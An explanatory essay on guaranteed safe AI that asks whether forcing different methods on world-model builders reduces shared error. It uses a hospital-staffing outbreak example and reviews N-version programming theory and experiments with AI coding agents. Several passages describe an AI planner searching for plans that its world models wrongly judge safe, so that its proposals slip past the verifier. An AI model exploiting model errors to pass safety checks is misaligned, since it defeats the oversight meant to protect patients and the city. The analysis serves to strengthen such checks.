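# Forcing diversity in world models through different formalisms, data, abstraction levels and information barriers

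## World models, safety guarantees and the problem of shared error

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that rest on more than testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

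What the verifier proves about the world model holds for the world only as far as the model is right. One natural precaution is to have several builders (people, teams or AI systems) write separate models, and to check every plan against all of them. This helps only where at least one of the models is right, and builders who learned from the same textbooks may well make the same mistakes. It is an open question whether giving them different ways of working would make their errors overlap less.

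### An outbreak as an example

Suppose a new respiratory infection reaches a city, and an AI system proposes a hospital staffing plan that sets how many doctors and nurses work on each ward each week, and therefore how many beds the city can use. The safety specification might be that the chance of patients outnumbering staffed beds on any day stays below one per cent. To check the plan, the verifier needs an outbreak model.

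A common kind divides the population into compartments. The SEIR model, which Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, take as their standard case, has people who are susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N, dE/dt = βSI/N − σE, dI/dt = σE − γI, dR/dt = γI

Here N is the whole population, β is the number of people one infectious person infects per day while everyone else is susceptible, 1/σ is the mean time from infection to becoming infectious, and 1/γ is the mean infectious period. The ratio β/γ is R0, the mean number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. In the example R0 is 2, so β = 0.4 if people stay infectious for a mean of five days. One case leads to two and then four. The number of people currently infected (E and I together) starts to fall only once half the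 city has caught the disease, when each new case infects fewer than one other on average. By then so many people are infectious that the epidemic goes on to infect about 80 per cent of the population in total, if nobody changes their behaviour.

Whether the staffing plan works depends on details that these four equations leave out, such as how many cases need a bed and whether recovered people stay immune.

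### A valid proof about the wrong world

The worry about proofs of this kind predates guaranteed safe AI. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin) recalls that in 1960 the American missile-warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct, and thought such proofs should not make anyone feel safer. If the designers' model of the sky omitted the moon, the program could have matched the model perfectly and still raised the alarm. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, likewise writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

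Kobeissi (2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code itself, and one of them was a wrong constant.

In the outbreak example, the fault could be a missing arrow. Datta and colleagues describe a model with no path from recovered back to susceptible, so immunity never wears off, and its projections were visibly wrong. They also show a wrong structure whose adjustable parameters partly made up for the error, so the curves looked reasonable. Across their experiments, wrong structures led to wrong projections in over 87 per cent of cases. The remaining cases are more dangerous for a safety check, because a plausible curve gives nobody a reason to look at the structure behind it.

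Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for actions that score well in the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that finds a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. Its world model predicts a safe trip because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A staffing AI that looks for the cheapest acceptable plan would likewise tend to favour plans whose risks the outbreak model underestimates.

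Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee can be weakened to match. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves a plan safe over n steps, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 daily steps, that comes to about 90 per cent. They add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people read them. Both points seem right, but someone has to estimate ε, and a builder who has forgotten that immunity wanes will not include that error in the estimate.

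### Six levels, and room for more than one model

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale, according to how much safety each kind would provide if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
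| 3 | One probabilistic causal model or a distribution over several, perhaps made with machine learning, which human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning roughly that the simplification still covers everything the physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

An outbreak model is unlikely to get past Level 3, because nobody can derive from physics whether people with a cough will stay at home. For human behaviour, the paper instead suggests including a set of possible behaviours in the model and having the verifier check the specification for each one.

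The framework also allows several models. Its definition of a guaranteed safe system includes a "single, set of, or distribution of" world models. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier plan of Dalrymple's, describes the expected result as more like a collection of models than a single one, because the sciences contain competing theories. The definition doesn't specify how the members of a set should differ. If one system fits a distribution to one body of data, that distribution covers only the theories the system can express. If none of those theories allows immunity to wane, the distribution will fail to predict the second wave, even if it is wide.

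### AI systems as builders

Writing world models by hand is slow, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose that large language models write them as probabilistic programs that people can read. They think this could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much auditing follows. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that the language model writes the code and running the code produces the predictions, so anyone can reproduce them exactly and a verifier can check them. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes a program in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic model checkers. The checker looks for violations, and the language model revises the program in response.

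Such systems already exist for epidemics. EpiAgent, built by Datta and colleagues, starts from a scenario in plain language and looks up relevant passages in epidemiology texts. A language model then drafts a graph of health states and the permitted moves between them. The system checks the graph for impossible moves, such as one straight from susceptible to recovered, and sends the draft back with any errors marked. Once the graph passes, another language model turns it into a simulator, which the system fits to real case and death counts. Further agents check that no health state has a negative count and that the counts add up to the total population.

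This has also become cheap. In *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025), AI agents carried out an epidemic-modelling study, from the question to the final report, for about $1.57 on average. A city could afford hundreds of parallel models at that price, but they might not be independent of one another.

Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026), in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, come closest to the hospital example. They asked an AI agent to compare vaccination strategies for an invented virus in Italy, with R0 at about 2.5, nobody immune, and 55,000 beds available. In the published run, demand without vaccination peaked at roughly 95,000 beds and stayed above capacity for 33 days. Across four runs of the study, the agent made the same key modelling choices and varied only what the instructions had left open, such as the vaccination rates and the length of the school and workplace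 restrictions. This is limited evidence, because all four runs used the same language model, the instructions prescribed several of the choices, and the framework is designed to make runs consistent. The agreement also doesn't show that the choices were wrong, only that separate runs can differ very little when the agent isn't asked to vary them.

*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) gives a clear example of shared error from robotics. It compares world models, written as code, of a robot arm with two links. The angles of the two joints determine the position of the fingertip, but every baseline program, across three different language models, moved the fingertip as if it were a free-floating point, and planning suffered. The language models may have made the same omission because they shared a default. EpiAgent's language model showed a default of this kind when it worked without the textbook passages.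 It fell back on the simplest compartment graphs and often left out waning immunity.

### N-version programming

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. A spare pump protects a plant because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that copying a program copies its design faults, so all the copies fail on the same input. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, N teams instead write programs for the same task without talking to each other. All N programs run on each input, and a vote or some other rule determines the output. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it believed this would restrict communication between software and system engineers.

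Independence is appealing partly because it would reduce the testing needed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a program must handle about 46,000 cases in a row without a failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, where a case is one situation put to the program. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives about 460 cases. If two versions failed independently, testing each on 460 cases could therefore replace testing one on 46,000. The temptation to assume independence is greater with outbreaks, because nobody will ever observe even 460 of them under comparable conditions.

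*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) extends the idea from programs to AI models. It proposes training several models with different architectures or on different portions of the data, then combining their outputs by vote. It recommends ensembles on the grounds that their models make independent errors, but it assumes this independence, which needs to be shown.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful. In a passage on testing they consider two redundant components, for instance a camera and a radar that both look for obstacles. If each fails at a rate of at most 1/n, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n², but only on the condition that the failures are independent. Independence has an exact meaning here, which Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, spell out: the probability that both fail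 on a case equals the product of their separate probabilities. In general the second factor is a conditional one:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

If two outbreak models, A and B, are each wrong on 1 case in 100 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 case in 10,000. If B is wrong on 30 per cent of the cases A gets wrong, both are wrong on 3 cases in 1,000, which is thirty times as many. If B is wrong on every case A gets wrong, both are wrong on 1 case in 100, the same rate as A alone, so adding B gives no protection against A's errors.

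A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions are wrong on the same case. A few will happen by chance even among independent versions. Errors are correlated when coincident failures happen more often than independence would produce. Theory and experiments suggest that separately written programs will have correlated errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which AI agents replaced the human programmers.

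### Wrong verdicts, and what builders could do differently

An outbreak model can be wrong about a staffing plan in two ways. It misses a hazard when it rates an unsafe plan as safe, for example because it predicts enough beds and the city runs out. It raises a false alarm when it rates a safe plan as unsafe, which costs money or delays a plan that would have worked. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an over-strict checker lets fewer failures through but raises more spurious alarms, while an over-lenient checker does the reverse.

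Parallel models also shift the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. Under a joint-acceptance rule, the city adopts a plan only if the verifier finds it safe under every model. A hazard then gets through only if every model misses it, so the extra models add less protection the more their errors are correlated. False alarms accumulate, because any one model can block a plan. If two models each reject 5 safe plans in 100, together they reject between 5, if they reject the same plans, and 10, if their rejections don't overlap.

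The simplest way to get different models is to have the builders work separately. This produces unforced diversity, the differences that arise because people, or runs of an AI system, happen to go about things differently. Forced diversity means assigning the builders different methods. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this decision from its effect. A manager can order two teams to use different notations, and the models will look nothing alike, but the aim is for them to fail on different cases. Two outbreak models that look very different can both leave out the fact that immunity wanes.

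Builders of world models could vary four obvious things. They could use different formalisms, which are modelling languages with their own rules of meaning. For example, one builder might write differential equations and another a Markov chain in which individual infections happen at random. They could work from different data, such as hospital admissions for one and traces of virus in sewage for another. They could model at different levels of abstraction, with one averaging over the whole city and another following households and wards. Or they could have access to different information, so that nobody sees a colleague's draft and not everyone starts from the same handbook. Each of these might reduce the error the models share, but it might also just produce worse models, or models that differ in everything except the assumption that makes the plan fail.

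## Why separately built versions fail together, and what forcing diversity can change

Experiments in the 1980s showed that programmers who work apart make related mistakes far more often than early advocates of N-version programming had expected. Probability theory from the same decade explains why and gives conditions under which using different methods would do better.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

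*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students wrote separately from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work but let them use any reference books. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

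The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and checked the results against a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were individually good; six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 case in 100. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 130 cases would have had more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

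About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. One program failed on 231 cases for this reason and another on 37, and the first also failed on all 37. Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is unreliable in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. So a shared mistake can produce very few shared failures. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that many shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Comparing the internal workings of two outbreak models would therefore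 be a poor substitute for comparing their outputs.

Having the same teacher doesn't explain the pattern, because every shared fault that had been analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In questionnaires, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem had caused them most trouble, which suggests that the programs shared faults because the students found the same parts difficult.

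The experiment covered only one small task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson noted that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless. Language models have since made it easy to write many versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, and Ron and colleagues' experiment used AI agents instead of students.

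A second program is still worth having, but it helps much less than multiplying error rates would suggest. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) used the published failure counts to pair every Virginia program with every Irvine program. On average, a single program failed on 702 cases in a million, while both programs in a pair failed on about 11, which is 64 times fewer. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.36 cases in a million, so the pairs failed about 30 times as often as independence would predict.

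The pairs also varied widely around this average. Only 36 of the 162 pairs ever failed together. In another 54, both programs failed but never on the same case, and in the remaining 72, at least one program never failed. By Knight and Leveson's counts, two pairs that shared an Irvine program account for more than a third of all joint failures.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as objecting that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had come out differently, and that the student programmers had not followed the method properly. In one UCLA experiment, two-person teams wrote six flight-control programs in six programming languages, and only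 one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Avizienis called Knight and Leveson's procedure a "casual programming process". He and his allies thought the experiment involved too little testing and too small a problem, and lacked proper rules for keeping the programmers apart.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. Nobody had published failure rates for the six UCLA programs. Programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.07 per cent in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although they conceded that the earlier test cases may have been deliberately hard. On isolation, they said that some of their students had been 3,000 miles apart and had never heard of each other. A NASA-led group that included one of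 the critics, John Kelly, had also tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a process close to UCLA's, and reached the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson.

The reply is convincing on independence. Knight and Leveson agreed that only a controlled experiment could settle the separate question of whether a stricter process would have reduced the correlation.

Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA designs were practically identical and differed mostly in syntax, even though the teams worked in six languages. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and laid down algorithms, variables and data structures. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were all in Pascal, but their specification ran to about six pages and described only what the program should do. A city could similarly ask one builder for differential equations and another for a Markov chain, but give both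 the same diagram of health states. If the diagram leaves out waning immunity, both models will leave it out too.

### Why some cases catch everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that separately built versions cannot be expected to fail independently if some cases are harder than others. A given method could produce many different versions, some more likely than others. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn from this distribution gets case x wrong. If the builder is an AI system run many times with the same instructions, θ(x) is roughly the share of the resulting models that are wrong about x.

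Let p(x) be the probability that case x comes up. One version's overall chance of being wrong is the average difficulty:

P(one wrong) = Σ p(x) θ(x) = E[θ]

Now let two isolated builders use the same method. On a particular case x, each is wrong with probability θ(x), and neither result affects the other:

P(both wrong on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

Averaging over the cases gives

P(both wrong) = Σ p(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²]

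The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranged, this is Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both wrong) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence would give. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every case that can come up is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions built by the same method will on average fail together more often than independent ones, even though the builders never influenced each other. (If they did influence each other, for instance through a common handbook, even the multiplication for a single case may no longer hold.)

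Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins and two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and so that the other coin lands tails too. In the same way, when one outbreak model gets a plan wrong, the plan is more likely to be hard to judge, so the other model is more likely to be wrong about it too.

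The effect can be large even when no case is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which no program fails on about 99 per cent of cases. On each of the remaining cases, between 1 and 10 per cent of the programs fail. A single program then fails on about 2 cases in 10,000, and two programs fail together on about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five programs with a majority vote would fail about 100 times less often than one program, while the independence formula predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times.

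### Giving the builders different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to builders who use different methods. Method A has its own difficulty function θA and method B has θB, because a tool or notation that makes one case easy may make another hard. The derivation runs as before. On a given case x both versions are wrong with probability θA(x)θB(x), and the average over cases is E[θAθB]. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

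P(both wrong) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If A's hard cases are easy for B, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the city has to judge two unsafe staffing plans that are equally likely to come up. One is for an outbreak in which immunity wears off within months, and the other is for an outbreak that spreads mainly through care homes. A model is wrong if it misses the hazard. Models built with method A miss the waning immunity 18 per cent of the time and the care-home hazard 2 per cent of the time, so they are wrong 10 per cent of the time on average. The city can have the second builder use method A too, or method B or C instead, which are also wrong 10 per cent of the time on average. The numbers are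 invented.

| Second builder's method | Misses waning immunity | Misses care-home hazard | Covariance with A | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | +0.0064 | 0.0164 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.06 | +0.0032 | 0.0132 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.0064 | 0.0036 |

The entry for A with A, for instance, is (0.18² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0164. If errors were independent, every row would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0100. Method B has a milder form of A's weakness, and pairing A with B instead of with A removes about a fifth of the joint errors. Method C has the opposite weakness, and pairing it with A removes almost four fifths.

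A second method can differ from A, be equally good on average, and still not help. A method that missed waning immunity 20 per cent of the time and never missed the care-home hazard would also be wrong 10 per cent of the time. But pairing it with A gives 0.0180, which is worse than using A twice, because it is even weaker than A where A is already weak.

It is unclear how often real methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the difficulty functions of the two universities in the Knight and Leveson data. The correlation was negative in another experiment, for which Knight and a colleague had seeded programs with errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They think the correlation will usually be positive, and that nobody could justify assuming a negative one for a real system. Rows like B's in the table are therefore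 more realistic than rows like C's.

With more than two builders, the number of methods matters as well as which ones are used. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system fails only when every version fails, and the methods are otherwise interchangeable, the best design uses all the methods and spreads them as evenly as possible. Five builders with three methods should split two, two and one rather than three, one and one. The result applies to missed hazards under a joint-acceptance rule, because a hazard gets through only if every version misses it. It doesn't carry over to majority voting, where mixing methods can make failure more likely.

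### When one method is worse than the other

Real methods are unlikely to be equally good. If differential equations are the best way to model an outbreak, forcing one builder to use another method may produce a worse model.

Suppose a method D misses waning immunity 10 per cent of the time and the care-home hazard half the time. Its average error is 30 per cent, three times that of A, but pairing it with A gives a joint error of (0.18 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50)/2 = 0.014, lower than the 0.0164 from using A twice. Suppose another method, E, is ten percentage points worse than D on each plan, so it misses the hazards 20 and 60 per cent of the time. Its covariance with A is the same as D's, −0.016, but the pair's joint error is 0.024. Although both pairs fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent, only A with D does better than using A twice. Covariance alone is therefore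 a bad guide to which method to add.

The second method's performance matters most where the first is weak. In this example, its error rate on waning immunity counts nine times as much as its error rate on the care-home hazard, because A is nine times as likely to miss waning immunity. A method that missed waning immunity 20 per cent of the time would not improve on a second A even if it never missed the care-home hazard. More generally, Salako (2012) shows in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* that pairing A with another method can be better than pairing A with A only if the other method is better than A on at least one case.

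Leaving out the best method altogether can also help. A method that errs only on waning immunity and one that errs only on care homes never miss the same hazard, however weak each of them is. Littlewood and colleagues argue that in software, two inferior but very different methods can beat any pairing of the two best. This has a drawback under a joint-acceptance rule, because weak models may also raise many false alarms.

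All of this supposes that the city knows the difficulty functions, which it won't. Salako gives a result that holds without them. A squared difference cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB]

and therefore E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. In words, a mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. If a city has no idea which of two methods is better, and would otherwise toss a coin and give the winner to both builders, forcing them to use one each cannot increase the expected joint error. Even method E passes this test: A with A gives 0.0164, E with E gives 0.20, and the mixed pair's 0.024 is far below the average of about 0.108. Mixing costs something only if the city would have picked A anyway.

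### Forcing as insurance against the worse method

Forcing diversity is mainly meant to keep the two methods from leading to the same mistakes. Popov and colleagues ask whether it would still be worthwhile if it failed at this, compared with letting each builder choose freely.

Their theorem concerns the chance of getting two faulty versions, not the average rate of joint failure. Let the worse method produce a faulty version with probability f, and the better method with probability kf, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.1, the better method does so a tenth as often. In the worst case, any two faulty versions fail together whenever the better of them fails, so a pair is safe from joint failure only if at least one version has no faults.

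If the manager forces one builder to use each method, the chance that both versions are faulty is

forced: kf × f = kf²

If builders choose for themselves, let each pick the better method with probability α. A version is then faulty with probability αkf + (1 − α)f, and for two separate builders the chance is

free choice: f²(αk + 1 − α)²

Free choice is better only if (αk + 1 − α)² is less than k. Taking square roots gives 1 − α(1 − k) < √k, and so α > (1 − √k)/(1 − k). Since 1 − k = (1 − √k)(1 + √k), this simplifies to

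α > 1/(1 + √k)

For k = 0.1 the threshold is 0.76, so leaving the choice to builders works better than forcing only if they pick the better method more than 76% of the time. The threshold is close to one half when the methods are nearly equal, and rises towards 1 as the better method approaches perfection. Builders who choose at random pick the better method only half the time, so forcing always works better than random choice unless the methods are equally good.

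Suppose f is 0.2 and k is 0.1. With forcing, the probability that both versions are faulty is 0.004. With free choice, it is 0.0121 if the builders choose at random, 0.04 if they all choose the worse method out of fashion or habit, and 0.0004 if they all choose the better one. In that last case, forcing raises the worst-case risk tenfold. The theorem therefore supports forcing mainly when nobody knows which method is better for the task. A manager with good evidence about this faces what Popov and colleagues call a dilemma. Two versions from the better method have the lower worst-case risk, but a mixed pair offers some hope that the faults will affect different cases.

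They illustrate the comparison with C and Pascal programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors. Among programs that failed on at most 1 per cent of cases, 45 of the 217 in C had faults, but only 3 of the 29 in Pascal. If builders choose the language freely, most pairs consist of two C programs, and both programs are faulty in 3.9 per cent of all pairs. Forcing each pair to use both languages lowers this to 2.1 per cent. Both programs failed on the same case in 2.3 per cent of pairs with free choice and 1.6 per cent with forcing.

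Forcing helped here because it guaranteed that every pair contained a Pascal program, and Pascal happened to be the better language for this problem. It did not make the errors more different. When both programs were faulty, they shared a failing case in about 76 per cent of the mixed pairs, compared with 60 per cent of the freely chosen ones. A manager who had known that Pascal was better could have used it for both programs, and both would have been faulty only about 1 per cent of the time.

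Every outbreak model has faults, so this version of the theorem isn't directly useful for world models. But the proof works for any standard of quality. For example, if "faulty" means "misses more than 1 hazard in 100", then f and kf are the probabilities that each method produces a model below that standard. The theorem assumes that the quality of one version is independent of the quality of the other. Two runs of the same language model with the same textbook might violate this assumption, because a poor textbook would make both versions worse.

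### No sizes, and no promises about a particular pair

These results rank options, but neither they nor the experiments show how large the benefit would be for a new project. Popov and colleagues illustrate this with two ratios from the Knight and Leveson data. Suppose both universities had written programs that failed 100 times less often. If pairs still failed 64 times less often than single programs, they would fail together on about 1 case in 10 million. If they still failed together 30 times more often than independent programs would, the figure would be about 1 in a billion. No theory shows which ratio would carry over, if either.

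Knowing the difficulty functions would settle the matter, but Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate them for a new program, since that would take many separately written versions. Engineers usually know only which mistakes people tend to make with their methods. How often those mistakes cause a failure also depends on which cases come up. For example, an epidemiologist may know that modellers who use differential equations tend to neglect clustering in households, but not how many staffing plans that would affect.

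The theorems also concern averages over everything the builders might have produced, whereas a city will have one particular pair of models, which may be much better or worse than average. In the Knight and Leveson data, some single programs were more reliable than some three-program systems with majority voting, although such systems were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. The builders' use of different methods is a reason to expect a better pair, but somebody has to test the pair to find out how good it is.

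Very reliable systems would take too long to test this way. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the failure rates required of life-critical software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases and never fail together in a million tests, the tests cannot show whether they fail together as rarely as independence predicts or ten times as often. Popov and colleagues add that independence is the wrong thing to worry about, because a pair that fails together 30 times as often as independence predicts may still be good enough, and a pair of poor versions may fail too often even if it does better than independence predicts.

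### World models have no gold program

All the measurements so far concern programs, which have specifications. Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a gold program to compare the others with. They accepted that all 28 programs, including the gold one, might share a fault, and considered this harmless because undetected common faults would only have strengthened their conclusion. With world models, such a fault is the main danger. The missile-warning program would have counted as correct if its specification had omitted the moon, but if several builders leave the moon out of their world models, all of those models are wrong.

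Some cases depend on facts that no builder knows, such as a new virus's ability to spread in a way nobody has seen before. On those cases θ(x) is close to 1 for every method. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of all cases, and the other 99 per cent are like the two staffing plans above. The joint error rises from 0.0164 to about 0.026 for A with A, and from 0.0036 to about 0.014 for A with C. Pairing A with C instead of another A then cuts the joint error by a factor of less than two, rather than more than four. Adding more builders cannot bring the error below 1 per cent unless one of them has data or knowledge that the others lack.

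It is also harder to tell whether a world model was wrong than it was with the radar programs, whose answers were either right or wrong. The staffing specification allows a 1 per cent chance of running out of beds, but a plan with a 5 per cent risk would still usually leave the city with enough beds, so one outbreak cannot show which model had the risk right. And if a model rejects a plan, the city never uses it, so nobody learns whether the rejection was a false alarm. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation, a period in which a city might see a handful of comparable outbreaks.

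The theorems assume that the probability p(x) that a case comes up doesn't depend on the versions. That is reasonable for radar echoes, but not for an AI planner, which looks for plans that will pass the check. Suppose it tries 1,000 cheap plans that are all unsafe, and each resembles one of the two in the example. If both builders use method A, an average of about 16 would pass both models. With A and C, the average would fall to 3.6, but the planner needs only one. As the planner tries more plans, a larger share of those that reach the city will be ones that both models wrongly pass, so a lower joint error on typical plans may give much less protection than it seems to.

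One advantage of AI builders over the students of the 1980s is their low cost. Littlewood and colleagues thought difficulty functions could not be measured in practice because nobody could afford enough versions, but at the $1.57 per study that Samaei and colleagues report, a few hundred runs per method would cost less than a month of one programmer's time. Researchers could write a detailed simulated city, treat it as reality, and show each AI builder only what a real health department would see. Counting how many of each method's models got each plan wrong would give θA, θB and their covariance directly. The results would apply only to the simulated city, though, and if the people who wrote it had forgotten the same things as the builders, the shared error would again go undetected.

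## How much error different AI builders share

In 2026, two groups of researchers had AI builders write programs for the same tasks and varied the builders' methods. Nobody appears to have done this for world models, so the best evidence of shared error comes from programs and from language models' answers to test questions.

### Three measures of shared error

One measure, which Knight and Leveson also used, compares the number of coincident failures with the number that independence would produce. Suppose version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of T cases. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given case is

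P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ)

and the probability that exactly one version fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

The expected number of coincident failures is then T(1 − P₀ − P₁). A case counts once whether two versions fail on it or twenty, so this measure doesn't show how many builders made the same mistake.

Pairwise failure correlation, φ, compares two versions at a time. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than that. It has no value if one of the versions never fails. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split the joint error into two parts:

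P(both wrong) = pA pB + φ √(pA(1 − pA)) √(pB(1 − pB))

If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7 per cent of cases. Halving the correlation reduces this to about 2.4 per cent, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 1.7 per cent.

Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the possible benefit that voting delivers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, define it as

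effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average single reliability) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average single reliability)

Suppose single programs solve 88 per cent of problems on average, and three-way voting would solve 93 per cent if failures were independent. If voting actually solves 90 per cent, it achieves 2 of the 5 percentage points of improvement expected under independence, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

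### The interceptor problem with AI programmers

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor specification to five coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They paired 23 language models with three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) and gave each of the 69 combinations one attempt. The agents also received 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers. Twelve attempts produced no program in the required form, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer on at least one of 200 screening cases. The other 48 programs ran on a million random cases.

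Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Almost all of these shared failures came from one mistake. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 cases, and 16 of those programs failing on no others.

The mistake affects two conditions that depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The faulty programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees, but for a long, flat triangle the circumcircle is much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has radius 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a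 program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The entry test was unlikely to catch the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 cases in a million passes 200 random cases about 92 per cent of the time.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the rounding tolerance makes the answers differ in borderline cases. It fits the circle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has one correct answer and the programs got the geometry wrong.

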